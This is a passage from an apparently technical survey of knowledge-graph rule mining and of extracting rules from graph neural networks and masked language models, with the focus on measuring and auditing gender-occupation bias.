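AMIE, a widely used miner, starts with a conclusion that has no conditions, such as "x speaks y", and adds one condition at a time (Ławrynowicz, Galárraga and colleagues, *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining*, 2024). Adding "x comes from country z" leaves the rule unfinished, because nothing yet connects the country to the language. Adding "y is an official language of z" completes the rule that people speak an official language of the country they come from. Because an extra condition can never make a rule cover more facts, AMIE drops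 any rule that covers too few, along with all its longer versions. By default, it limits rules to three statements, including the conclusion.

AnyBURL learns rules by generalizing from individual examples. *Symbolic Rule-Based Knowledge Graph Completion* (Betz, 2025) illustrates this with a graph in which Anna speaks English. AnyBURL picks that fact and takes a random walk along Anna's other links, which leads to the UK, where she lives, and then to English, the UK's language. It then replaces names with variables or drops conditions. This path yields both "people speak the language of the place where they live" and "people who live in the UK speak English". AnyBURL repeats the process until its time runs out and keeps the rules that hold often enough.

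Some rules name specific entities, such as "people who live in the UK speak English" or "female → nurse". AnyBURL searches for such rules by default, but AMIE does so only if the user turns that option on. An auditor who ran AMIE with its default settings would therefore find no rule about women and nursing, however skewed the graph was.

### Support and confidence

The support of a rule is the number of its predictions that are already in the graph. Its confidence is the support divided by its total number of predictions. In the invented graph of 100 people, 8 of the 20 women are nurses, so "female → nurse" has a support of 8 and a confidence of 8/20, or 0.40. The base rate is 0.12, because 12 of the 100 people are nurses.

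Lift is confidence divided by the base rate. *Mining Path Association Rules in Large Property Graphs* (Sasaki and Karras, 2024) calculates it, among other measures, for rules in graphs.

| Rule | Support | Confidence | Base rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male → engineer | 36 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.1 |
| Female → nurse | 8 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 3.3 |
| Female → engineer | 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Male → nurse | 4 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.4 |

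An auditor sorting these rules by confidence would see "male → engineer" first, although men are only slightly more likely than people in general to be engineers. Sorting by lift puts the stronger association, between women and nursing, at the top. By default, AMIE also discards rules with a confidence below 0.10. Even if the auditor enabled rules that name specific entities, the list would include the rule about female nurses but not the one about male nurses, which the auditor needs for comparison.

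Lift can also be high by coincidence. If one person in a graph of 100 people is the only member of a group and the only person with some occupation, the rule linking that group to that occupation has a lift of 100. Rule miners filter out such coincidences by requiring a minimum support. But if each person has one occupation, a rule linking a four-member group to an occupation has a support of at most 4, so a minimum of 5 hides any occupational bias against that group.

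Missing facts distort confidence because the ordinary measure counts every missing fact as false. If the graph gains 20 women with no recorded occupation, the confidence of "female → nurse" falls from 0.40 to 8/40, or 0.20, and the skew looks half as strong. A variant called PCA confidence leaves out people with no recorded occupation, so it stays at 0.40. PCA stands for "partial completeness assumption", the assumption that if the graph lists any occupation for a person, it lists all of them.

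The true share of nurses among the 40 women could be anywhere from 0.20, if none of the 20 women without a recorded occupation is a nurse, to 0.70, if all of them are. The variant gives the right answer only if these 20 women resemble the others. They may not, because people tend to record what strikes them as worth mentioning.

The assumption also suits some relations better than others. Ławrynowicz and colleagues consider it sensible for birthplaces but not for languages, since if a graph lists only French for Emmanuel Macron, a prediction that he speaks English would count as an error. Weikum and colleagues apply both measures to the rule that the husband of a child's mother is the child's father. In their small example graph, the rule makes five predictions. All are true, but the graph contains only two of them, so ordinary confidence is 2/5. The variant gives 2/3 because it ignores the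 predictions about Barack Obama's two daughters, as the graph does not list him as anyone's father. It still counts the prediction about Prince Harry as an error, because the graph lists Charles as the father of William but not of Harry.

### Rules as evidence of bias

Weikum and colleagues suggest that mined rules can reveal biases in a graph. Their examples are "actors are usually millionaires" and "Nobel laureates are mostly men". The first may arise because the graph covers stars and omits less successful actors, in which case adding those actors would weaken the rule. The second reflects an imbalance in the world, so adding missing data would not remove it. An auditor needs outside knowledge to tell the two cases apart.

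Sasaki and Karras tried such a check on data covering about 1.6 million users of the social network Pokec. They looked for rules linking a user's gender to following someone who had registered a particular education, and found 671 with a support of at least 500. They conclude that men are more likely than women to have friends who registered their education.

The paper's figures conflict, however. The supports add up to 296,855 for 804,327 men and 466,725 for 828,275 women. Dividing each total by the size of the group should give the sum of the confidences, which would be 0.37 for men and 0.56 for women, but the paper reports 2.45 and 1.43. The calculated sum is higher for women and the reported sum is higher for men, so the study illustrates the method without establishing the direction of the bias.

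A rule that Sasaki and Karras mined from DBpedia is more informative, mainly because of its exceptions. The rule is that a person's birthplace is a populated place, and it had a confidence of 0.997. They examined 302 birthplaces that broke it. Of these, 242 were places such as palaces and lakes. The other 60, including Oaxaca in Mexico and Misiones Province in Argentina, were populated places that weren't labeled as such in DBpedia. They report that the incomplete data came especially from Africa and South America, so the rule helped them find a geographic gap even though it doesn't mention region.

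### Using the same rule to fill gaps

Weikum and colleagues explain that a graph's curators can use mined rules to add missing facts or to find doubtful ones. A mined rule can reveal bias in the graph, but using it in either of these ways can also cause bias.

Suppose a curator uses "female → nurse" to fill in the missing occupations of 20 women. The graph now lists 28 of its 40 women as nurses. If these 20 women have the same mix of occupations as the other 20, 12 of the added facts are false. Anyone who mines the graph again will find the same rule with a confidence of 0.70 instead of 0.40. PCA confidence no longer helps, because it ignores only women with missing occupations, and there are none left.

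Using rules to find doubtful facts carries the opposite risk. A program that treated "Nobel laureates are men" as a soft constraint would flag Marie Curie's prizes for review, and a hurried curator might delete them.

Mined rules also produce many errors unrelated to social bias. Ławrynowicz and colleagues report that AMIE's rules had a precision of 30 to 40 percent on YAGO2, a graph of about a million facts. A curator who accepted these predictions unchecked would add more false facts than true ones.

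### Learning rules by gradient descent

AMIE and AnyBURL count how often each candidate rule holds. Other systems learn rules by gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, which makes many small adjustments to a model's numbers to improve its predictions. *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) introduced Neural LP, the first system to learn both the rules and their confidences this way.

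Neural LP represents each relation as a matrix with a row and a column for every entity. An entry is 1 if the relation links the two entities and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the matrices for "mother" and "brother" counts the paths from each person through their mother to her brothers, which identifies maternal uncles. At each step, Neural LP uses a weighted mix of all the relations, and training increases the weights of those that lead to right answers. Multiplying the weights along a rule's path gives its confidence.

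Yang and colleagues divide all of Neural LP's confidences for a relation by the highest one, so the best rule gets 1.00 however often it fails. For the relation between a person and the place where they married, the top rule was that people marry in places within their country of nationality. Taken literally, its confidence of 1.00 would mean that everyone had married in every town in their country.

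A deeper problem is that Neural LP's weights can give wrong rules the same confidence as correct ones. Suppose it is learning who a man's brothers-in-law are. Two correct rules are "his wife's brother" and "his sister's husband". To learn both, it might give "wife" and "sister" a weight of 0.5 each at the first step, and "brother" and "husband" 0.5 each at the second. Each correct rule then has a confidence of 0.25, but so do two wrong ones: "his wife's husband", who is the man himself, and "his sister's brother", who is either the man or his own brother.

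Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019) prove in *DRUM* that this kind of error is unavoidable when a model has one set of weights for rules of a fixed length. If two correct rules have no steps in common, the model must also learn mixtures of them, each with a confidence at least as high as that of the less confident correct rule. Their system, DRUM, learns several sets of weights and adds up the results, so one set can represent "wife, then brother" and another "sister, then husband" without the mixtures.

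A comparison of Neural LP and DRUM used a dataset of family relationships. Two of Neural LP's top three rules for "son" were wrong, including one that treats a person's brother as that person's son. Two computer science students, who did not know which system had produced which list, read down each list until they reached a rule they considered wrong. For "father", they accepted 2 of Neural LP's rules before the first error and 5 of DRUM's. For "sister", they accepted 3 and 10, and for "uncle", 6 from each system.

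A reader can also accept a rule that contains a social assumption. One of DRUM's top three rules for "wife" treats the mother and father of the same child as a married couple, which is wrong for unmarried parents.

Both systems build their rules from relations alone, so neither can express "female → nurse" directly, but they can still reproduce it through a rule such as "a person has the same occupation as somebody of the same gender". In the invented graph, this rule gives a woman with no recorded occupation 8 paths to "nurse", 4 to "engineer" and at most 1 to any other occupation. It gives a man with no recorded occupation 36 paths to "engineer" and 4 to each other occupation. Because both systems count paths, this rule alone would lead them to predict "nurse" for every such woman and "engineer" for every such man.

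### What readability costs in accuracy

To predict a missing fact, a program has to combine the confidences of all the rules that support each candidate. The simplest method is to take the highest one. Another, called noisy-or, multiplies the rules' chances of being wrong and subtracts the product from 1.

Noisy-or works badly when rules overlap, even if each rule is accurate. In the invented graph, suppose again that 15 of the 20 women went to the same girls' school and that 6 of those 15 are nurses. "Female → nurse" and "went to the girls' school → nurse" both have a confidence of 0.40. For a former pupil, noisy-or gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.64, although only 40 percent of the former pupils are nurses. The prediction is too high because the program has counted much the same evidence twice.

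Betz therefore trained a simple model, logistic regression, to learn the weights of all the rules together. The table compares AnyBURL's rules with other predictors by mean reciprocal rank, where higher is better. FB15k-237 is an extract from Freebase, Codex-M comes from Wikidata, and WN18RR contains relations between word meanings. Betz took the figures for DRUM, Neural LP and NBFNet from earlier publications, which do not cover Codex-M.

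| Predictor | FB15k-237 | Codex-M | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyBURL rules, highest confidence first | 0.331 | 0.320 | 0.497 |
| AnyBURL rules, learned weights | 0.365 | 0.348 | 0.500 |
| Neural LP | 0.240 | n/a | 0.435 |
| DRUM | 0.343 | n/a | 0.486 |
| TransE (embeddings) | 0.313 | 0.303 | 0.227 |
| ComplEx (embeddings) | 0.348 | 0.337 | 0.477 |
| HittER* (embeddings) | 0.361 | 0.339 | 0.469 |
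| NBFNet (graph neural network) | 0.415 | n/a | 0.551 |

Once the program learns their weights, readable rules are at least as accurate as embeddings. They score about 0.05 lower than NBFNet, a graph neural network from 2021, on both benchmarks for which there are figures. Learning the weights makes the rules somewhat less readable, because each rule's weight then depends on all the other rules and is no longer a proportion that a reader can check by counting. None of these programs should fill gaps without human review, since on FB15k-237 the rules with learned weights ranked the right answer first in only 28 percent of cases, and NBFNet did so in 32 percent.

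Rules that name particular things, such as "people who live in the UK speak English", can express stereotypes, but they also account for much of the rule set's accuracy. When Betz removed them, the score on Codex-M without learned weights fell from 0.320 to 0.244. Removing the rules that chain relations together reduced it only to 0.308. A developer who banned every rule of the same form as "female → nurse" would therefore lose a lot of accuracy.

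Banning only the rules that mention gender would probably lose fewer useful rules, but it would keep "went to the girls' school → nurse", in which the school is a proxy for gender.

### Too many rules to read

AnyBURL mined 5,084,903 rules in an hour from the 272,115 facts in FB15k-237, or about 19 rules for every fact. An auditor reading one rule per second without stopping would need 59 days to read them all. Hundreds of rules may support a single prediction, so even the explanation of one fact can be too long to read.

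Some of the rules are also poor explanations. One that Betz discusses predicts that the physicist Michael Fisher worked at King's College because he had worked at Leiden University. The rule has a confidence of about 0.08 and describes a coincidence in the careers of a few people. An auditor can read it easily but would learn little from it about why people work at King's College.

### Rules of the data and rules of the model

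If AnyBURL's rules make the predictions, an auditor who reads them is reading the model itself. If an embedding model or a generator such as ARK makes the predictions, rules mined from its training data describe only the data, and the model may have learned something different. Neural LP and DRUM are closer to the first case because their rules come from the weights that make the predictions, but rules extracted from a trained network may not be sound.

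Betz gives an example of a model failing to follow a strong rule. The training data stated that Australia contains the Northern Territory and that the Northern Territory contains the city of Darwin. AnyBURL had mined the rule that if one place contains a second, and the second contains a third, then the first contains the third. When asked what else contains Darwin, the rule-based program ranked Australia first, while ComplEx ranked six Australian states, none of which contains Darwin, above Australia. Betz suggests that ComplEx relied on the similarity between those states and the Northern Territory.

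Embedding models can also make predictions that no sensible rule would explain. In a test where ComplEx had to predict a festival at which the film *Metropolis* had played, it ranked the United States and "natural death" just above the correct answer, the 39th Berlin International Film Festival. Betz thinks there may have been too few training facts about the better candidates, which left their embeddings close to their random starting values.

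In other cases, the rules and the models rely on the same facts. Two rules predicted that Fisher had worked at King's College, one because he had studied there and the other because of his job at Leiden. When Betz deleted both facts from the training data and retrained ComplEx, the average rank of King's College fell from 1.5 to 68.

A larger experiment tested whether embedding models find correct answers that rules miss. For each question, AnyBURL used its rules to generate up to 100 candidates, and an embedding model ranked only those. This restriction never made an embedding model less accurate on any of four benchmarks, and it usually improved accuracy. The rules can therefore generate most of the models' correct answers. But the experiment excludes every candidate that no rule supports, so it cannot reveal errors that arise from causes the rules don't capture. A list of mined rules would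 not contain those causes either.

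## Extracting the rules a trained model follows

An auditor who wants to learn what a trained model does, rather than what its data contain, has to extract the rules from the model itself. A program can derive them from the model's weights, or it can run test cases through the model and generalize from the outputs. The rules are useful only if they match the model's behavior.

Suppose a model predicts "engineer" for men with an engineering degree and "nurse" for anyone with a nursing license. Somebody extracts two rules from it:

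1. A person with a nursing license is a nurse.
2. A person with an engineering degree is an engineer.

Rule 1 is sound, which means it never derives a fact the model would not predict. Rule 2 is unsound because it derives "engineer" for women with an engineering degree, which the model does not predict. Together the two rules are complete, since they derive everything the model predicts. Changing rule 2 to "a man with an engineering degree is an engineer" would make the set sound and complete.

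An auditor who trusted the original rule 2 would conclude that the model treats men and women alike. Unsound rules can also make a model look worse than it is. If most people with a nursing license are women, a careless method might extract "a woman is a nurse", and the auditor would blame the model for using gender when it uses licenses. Sound rules can also mislead if some are missing. Rule 1 is sound, but it leaves out the unfair treatment of female engineers. A rule is sound if it matches the model, so a sound rule can still be false of the world.

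Rules read off a network's largest weights are often unsound. Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, note that this was true of Neural LP and DRUM, though other researchers have since adapted both systems to give sound and complete rules. Johnson, Kerce and Fekri (2025), in *GLIDR*, describe a similar difficulty with a newer rule learner, which gives each relation a weight at every position in a rule. The rule is easy to read only if one relation has most of the weight at each position. When they trained GLIDR on family relationships, the weight at one position was split between "aunt" and "uncle". The extracted rule was that X is Y's niece if Y is X's aunt or uncle, X is the niece of a third person, and Y is that person's brother. Because Y has to be a brother, the rule never identifies a woman's niece. Johnson and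 colleagues think the rule is a compromise between one for uncles and one for aunts.

### Networks that never withdraw a prediction

Morris and colleagues studied R-GCN, a popular graph neural network. It multiplies information from an entity's neighbors by learned weights, adds up the results, and predicts a fact if the score reaches a threshold. Some of the weights are usually negative, which makes sound rules hard to find.

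In an invented example, a network gives each woman 0.9 points towards "nurse", subtracts 0.4 for each engineering prize she has won, and predicts "nurse" at 0.8 points or more. It therefore predicts "nurse" for every woman without a prize. But "a woman is a nurse" is not a sound rule for this network, because one prize lowers a woman's score to 0.5, below the threshold. A Horn rule cannot express how adding a fact, here the prize, removes a prediction.

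A network is monotonic if adding facts never removes a prediction. Developers usually ensure this by setting all negative weights to zero after each training step. Extra facts can then never lower a score, which makes it easy to check whether a rule is sound. A program builds the smallest graph that meets the rule's conditions and runs the network on it. For the rule that every woman is a nurse, this graph contains one woman and no other facts. If the network predicts "nurse" for her, it will do so for every woman in any larger graph. For rules with several variables, the program must also test cases where two variables stand for the same entity.

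The restriction makes the network easier to inspect, but it also changes the network. If the weight for prizes in the example became zero and nothing else changed, the network would label a woman a nurse even if she had won ten engineering prizes.

Morris and colleagues trained ordinary R-GCNs on 11 datasets, ten times on each, and proved that none of the networks had any sound rules. They built some of the datasets by applying simple rules to an existing graph and adding the resulting facts, so these datasets contained rules to learn. On one of them, the ordinary network classified 99.66 percent of the test facts correctly, even though it had no sound rules. The monotonic version classified 99.67 percent correctly, and 98 percent of the rules used to build the dataset were sound for it.

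For each kind of prediction, Morris and colleagues found a type of neighbor that lowers the score, and showed that attaching enough of these neighbors pushes any score below the threshold. A rule could therefore be unsound because of a contrived graph with thousands of extra neighbors, even if the network follows it in every graph that anyone would realistically give it. In the example with prizes, "a woman is a nurse" is unsound but describes how the network treats almost every woman. An auditor who reported only sound rules would miss this bias. Morris and colleagues suggest relaxed definitions of soundness as future work.

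### What the restriction costs

The effect on accuracy depends on the data. The table gives the percentage of test facts that networks classified correctly. The figures for networks that add up their neighbors' information come from Morris and colleagues, and those for networks that average it come from *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025).

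| Dataset | Adding, ordinary | Adding, no negative weights | Averaging, ordinary | Averaging, no negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RRv1 (word meanings) | 94.0 | 95.2 | 93.7 | 95.5 |
| FB237v1 (from Freebase) | 68.4 | 75.0 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
| NELLv1 (facts from web pages) | 60.4 | 91.9 | 75.2 | 93.4 |
| LUBM (an artificial university) | n/a | n/a | 97.1 | 91.5 |
| Word meanings plus rules with exceptions | 89.0 | 66.9 | 86.2 | 71.6 |

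The restricted networks were more accurate on the first three datasets, which are standard benchmarks. Some of the gain may come from how the researchers set the thresholds. Morris and colleagues explain that few of the facts reserved for choosing a threshold were usable, because their networks can only link entities that already occur together in a fact. The restricted networks were slightly worse on two of the three benchmarks on a measure that does not depend on the threshold.

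The large losses in the last row come from rules with exceptions, such as "a person with no recorded date of death is alive". A monotonic network cannot learn this rule, because adding a date of death would have to remove the prediction that the person is alive. About half of the test facts were true, so guessing would have scored about 50 percent.

Morris and colleagues also tried a compromise, setting only the smallest weights to zero until a chosen share of the network's outputs could no longer fall when facts were added. On the same data, restricting about one output in eleven this way reduced accuracy from 89.0 to 79.5 percent, and restricting about half reduced it to 69.6 percent. A developer who needs sound rules for only a few sensitive relations, such as occupation, would still lose a noticeable amount of accuracy on data like these.

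*Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) adds the scoring formulas of embedding models to the networks so that they can link any two entities. DistMult's formula is monotonic if all its numbers are non-negative, but TransE's cannot be made monotonic. Its score depends on a distance, and raising a number in the tail's embedding can move the tail closer or further away. They report that the monotonicity restriction either reduced performance slightly or improved it.

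DistMult ignores the order of head and tail, so a rule that predicts a person's birthplace can be sound for a network that uses DistMult only if the reversed rule is sound too. The reversed rule predicts that Warsaw's birthplace is Marie Curie. For some of these networks, a finite list of rules has been proved both sound and complete. An auditor could in principle use the list to see everything such a network would ever predict, but a program may have to try every rule up to a certain size to produce it.

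### Rules with no conditions

Removing negative weights does not make an averaging network monotonic. Suppose a network treats a person's engineer colleagues as evidence that the person is an engineer. If the person's only colleague is an engineer, the average is 1. Adding 99 colleagues who are not engineers lowers it to 0.01, and the network may no longer predict that the person is an engineer.

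Morris and Horrocks prove that sound rules for such a network can depend on an entity's own labels and on which kinds of links it has, but not on what is at the other end of those links. For example, "a person who has an engineer as a colleague is an engineer" can be sound only if "a person who has any colleague is an engineer" is sound too.

Some of the rules Morris and Horrocks found had no conditions. Networks trained on LUBM had two such rules on average, and those trained on FB237v1 had 29. One of the LUBM rules was that everything is a publication. Morris and Horrocks trace this rule to the way the network collects information, which is along incoming links. Publications in LUBM have no incoming links, so the network had to predict "publication" for entities about which it received no information.

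The restriction to non-negative weights probably caused the absurd rule. Under it, a record with some information can never score lower than an empty one, so a network that predicts "publication" for an empty record must predict it for every record. An ordinary network could have learned that things with incoming links are not publications. Still, the extracted rule revealed a fault that the 91.5 percent accuracy figure would not have.

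The LUBM networks had also learned the sensible rule that research assistants are graduate students and the wrong rule that all graduate students are research assistants. Different networks trained on the same data learned different sound rules, so an auditor who has approved one network would have to extract the rules again after each retraining.

The number of sound rules is a poor measure of how well a network has learned. On data built from symmetrical rules, such as "if A is similar to B, then B is similar to A", the averaging networks classified practically every test fact correctly but had fewer than one sound rule on average. Networks that add instead of averaging had learned all the rules used to build the same kind of data.

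Morris and Horrocks can also give a sound rule for any single prediction by listing all the nearby facts the network used. On LUBM these rules had 25 conditions on average, too many for most readers to follow. But one of the simpler rules was enough to explain all but 22 of 1,990 correct predictions.

None of these experiments looked for social bias. The networks also distinguish entities only by their labels and links, so their rules cannot mention a particular entity such as "female". To find a rule such as "a woman is a nurse", an auditor would have to store gender and occupation as labels on each person instead of as triples that point to other entities.

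### Questioning a language model

These proofs apply only to certain kinds of network. A more general approach is to query the model without examining its internals. In 1992, the computer scientist Dana Angluin and two colleagues published a method for learning Horn rules this way. *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to two versions each of BERT and RoBERTa, language models that fill in blanks.

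The program makes up people from 26 yes-or-no variables: five periods of birth, nine continents or regions, ten occupations and two genders. It puts everything except the gender into a sentence with a blank for the pronoun, such as "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer." If the model fills the blank with a pronoun that matches the made-up person's gender, the program counts that person as possible, and otherwise as impossible.

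The program begins with no rules, so it treats every kind of person as possible and tests random examples until the model's output conflicts with that assumption. Suppose the first conflict is over a male nurse born in Europe before 1875, for whom the model fills in "She". The program adds the rule that no such person exists. If the next conflict is over a male nurse born in Asia after 1970, the program keeps only the traits the two people share, being male and being a nurse. It then tests a nurse from an unknown time and place. If the model still fills in "She", the rule becomes "no nurse is a man".

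When the model accepts somebody whom a rule excludes, the program weakens the rule. This can produce strange rules, such as "every female lawyer is from Australia", which the program extracted in all ten of the longest runs on the larger BERT model. The rule describes only the model's choices during those runs, where every sentence in which it chose "She" for a lawyer placed the lawyer in Australia.

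Angluin's original method can run forever if the model's behavior does not fit Horn rules, because it could keep adding and dropping the same wrong rules. Suppose a model accepts female nurses and male nurses but rejects nurses with no stated gender. Neither "every nurse is female" nor "every nurse is male" is right, because each rule would exclude nurses the model accepts. The right rule, "every nurse is female or male", has two conclusions, so it is not a Horn rule. Blum and colleagues' version recognizes such cases from the people the model has already accepted, stores them as exceptions and continues. They prove that it always finishes, although it can take exponentially long.

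To save time, they stopped each run after 50, 100 or 200 rounds of testing. They ran the program ten times per model at each limit and trusted the rules that appeared in at least seven runs. A run of 200 rounds took 12 to 16 hours. At that limit, five rules appeared in every run on all four models:

- No priest is a woman.
- No mathematician is a woman.
- No footballer is a woman.
- No banker is a woman.
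- No nurse is a man.

Blum and colleagues chose ten occupations for which the models already showed a clear bias, six linked to men and four to women. The two smaller models excluded women from all six occupations linked to men but excluded men outright only from nursing. Blum and colleagues conclude that bias against women is more common than bias against men. The larger models' results support this less well, since each model excluded women from five of the six occupations and men from three of the four.

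The rule "No nurse is a man" also sounds more absolute than the model's behavior. For a sentence based on a real male nurse born in Germany in 1905, one model gave "She" a probability of 79 percent and "He" 7 percent. The method records only the more probable pronoun, so it would extract the same rule from a model that gave "She" 51 percent and "He" 49. The wording of the test sentence also matters. Blum and colleagues cite earlier research in which changing the tense altered the links between gender and occupation.

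This experiment was small enough that an auditor could have tried every possible sentence instead of extracting rules. With "unknown" counted as an extra value, there are six periods, ten places and eleven occupations, which makes 660 sentences. The method becomes useful only when there are too many cases to try, and then the auditor has to rely on random samples.

### How much a random test can guarantee

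If a fixed set of rules matches the model's output in all 60 of 60 random cases, an auditor can be 95 percent confident that the rules differ from the model in under 5 percent of such cases. The calculation is the same as for the Westerns without a female director.

The calculation assumes that the auditor chose the rules before drawing the cases. A program that tests 200 sets of rules has 200 chances to pass an inaccurate set by luck, and would need 162 cases per test for the same confidence. Blum and colleagues' program could also reach its limit and stop before any set had passed.

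Even a correct test can miss rare cases. If a group makes up 1 percent of the cases, there is a 55 percent chance that none of its members is among the 60 tested, and the rules could be wrong about everyone in it. The guarantee also covers only cases like those in the test. Blum and colleagues' made-up people do not follow real population figures, so rules that are wrong about at most 5 percent of them could be wrong about more than 5 percent of the people a model will deal with.

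Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with such a guarantee in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*. They extracted decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the occupation nurse?" Each path through a tree can be read as a rule. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that, with at least 90 percent probability, the tree disagrees with the model on at most 20 percent of random sentences.

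The size of the sample depends on how many trees the program can choose from, because with enough trees one of them will fit by luck. Ozaki and colleagues count 3²² trees with three questions and 22 features, or about 31 billion. A tree that is wrong more than 20 percent of the time agrees with the model on all of *m* random sentences with a probability below 0.8ᵐ. Even if all 31 billion trees were that bad, the chance that any of them would pass is at most

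31 billion × 0.8ᵐ

This falls below 10 percent at 119 sentences. Ozaki and colleagues' own formula, which also covers trees that make a few mistakes on the sample, gives 124. Trees with 18 questions need 321 sentences, or 546 if the program accepts up to 15 mistakes.

The results agreed with the earlier ones. "Nurses are female" accounted for half of the common rules in the trees, followed by "industrialists are male" at 18 percent, "footballers are male" at 16 percent and "boxers are male" at 12 percent. In the trees, occupation also mattered more to the choice of pronoun than time or place of birth.

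A guarantee that allows 20 percent error is too loose for an audit of occupations. The sentences were split equally among eight occupations, so a tree could be wrong about every sentence on nurses, 12.5 percent of the total, and still satisfy the guarantee. Only 360 sentences were possible, and six of the 16 sample sizes that Ozaki and colleagues used were larger than that. Trying every sentence once would have taken less work than any of those six and given certainty.

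### What to do about an unwanted rule

Extracted rules can matter for decisions about people as well as for facts in a graph. Ozaki and colleagues cite 2003 work that extracted rules from neural networks for assessing credit risk, but they do not discuss whether the rules were fair to borrowers.

Suppose a bank's model follows two rules. It refuses a loan to anyone who has missed three payments, and to anyone who lives in a district where most residents belong to one ethnic group. If the bank extracts both rules and knows they are sound and complete, it can delete the district rule and use the payment rule in place of the model.

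If the list may be incomplete, the bank has to keep the model and correct its decisions. Approving every refused applicant from the district would go too far, because some have missed three payments. The bank needs to know which refusals have another reason, and it cannot learn that from an incomplete list.

Deleting one rule may not be enough either. Adding conditions to a sound rule leaves it sound, so "Refuse anyone who lives in the district and rents a home" is also sound. If the list contains such longer versions, the bank has to delete them too. A rule about a proxy, such as a school in the district, would have much the same effect as the deleted rule.

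The bank could instead retrain the model with a penalty for using the district, as Fisher and colleagues did for gender in embeddings. It would then have to extract the rules again, because the new model might use the school. Morris and Horrocks, Blum and colleagues, and Ozaki and colleagues extract rules but do not test whether removing one makes a model fairer or how it affects accuracy.

### Larger models and graph generators

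Blum and colleagues and Ozaki and colleagues tested the method only on BERT and RoBERTa, which date from 2018 and 2019, so their results do not show that it works on a current large language model. The method needs only a model's answers, which is an advantage with current models because many developers keep their weights secret. But it also needs every answer to be a yes or a no. BERT and RoBERTa almost always filled the blank with "He" or "She", but a current model might write "They" or decline to guess, and researchers would have to decide how to count those responses.

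Thanapalasingam and colleagues left the extraction of ARK's rules to future work. The proofs for graph neural networks do not apply to ARK, because it is a different kind of network. In principle, a program could extract the rules by questioning ARK. It could give ARK a small graph and count the graph as possible if ARK assigned it a probability above a chosen threshold.

The number of questions would be a problem. Blum and colleagues prove that their program needs at most

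(2*v* + 1)(*r* + *k*)

rounds of testing, where *v* is the number of variables, *r* is the number of rules in the shortest list that describes the model, and *k* is the number of cases that Horn rules cannot handle. With 26 variables, 20 rules and no such cases, the limit is 1,060 rounds, already five times as many as Blum and colleagues allowed. With one variable for each of the 24,000 entities in the smaller of ARK's Wikidata datasets, the limit for 20 rules would be about 960,000 rounds, each with its own batch of random graphs. An auditor could reduce this by grouping the entities, for example by replacing each director's name with a gender and a country, but would then find only rules about the groups chosen in advance.
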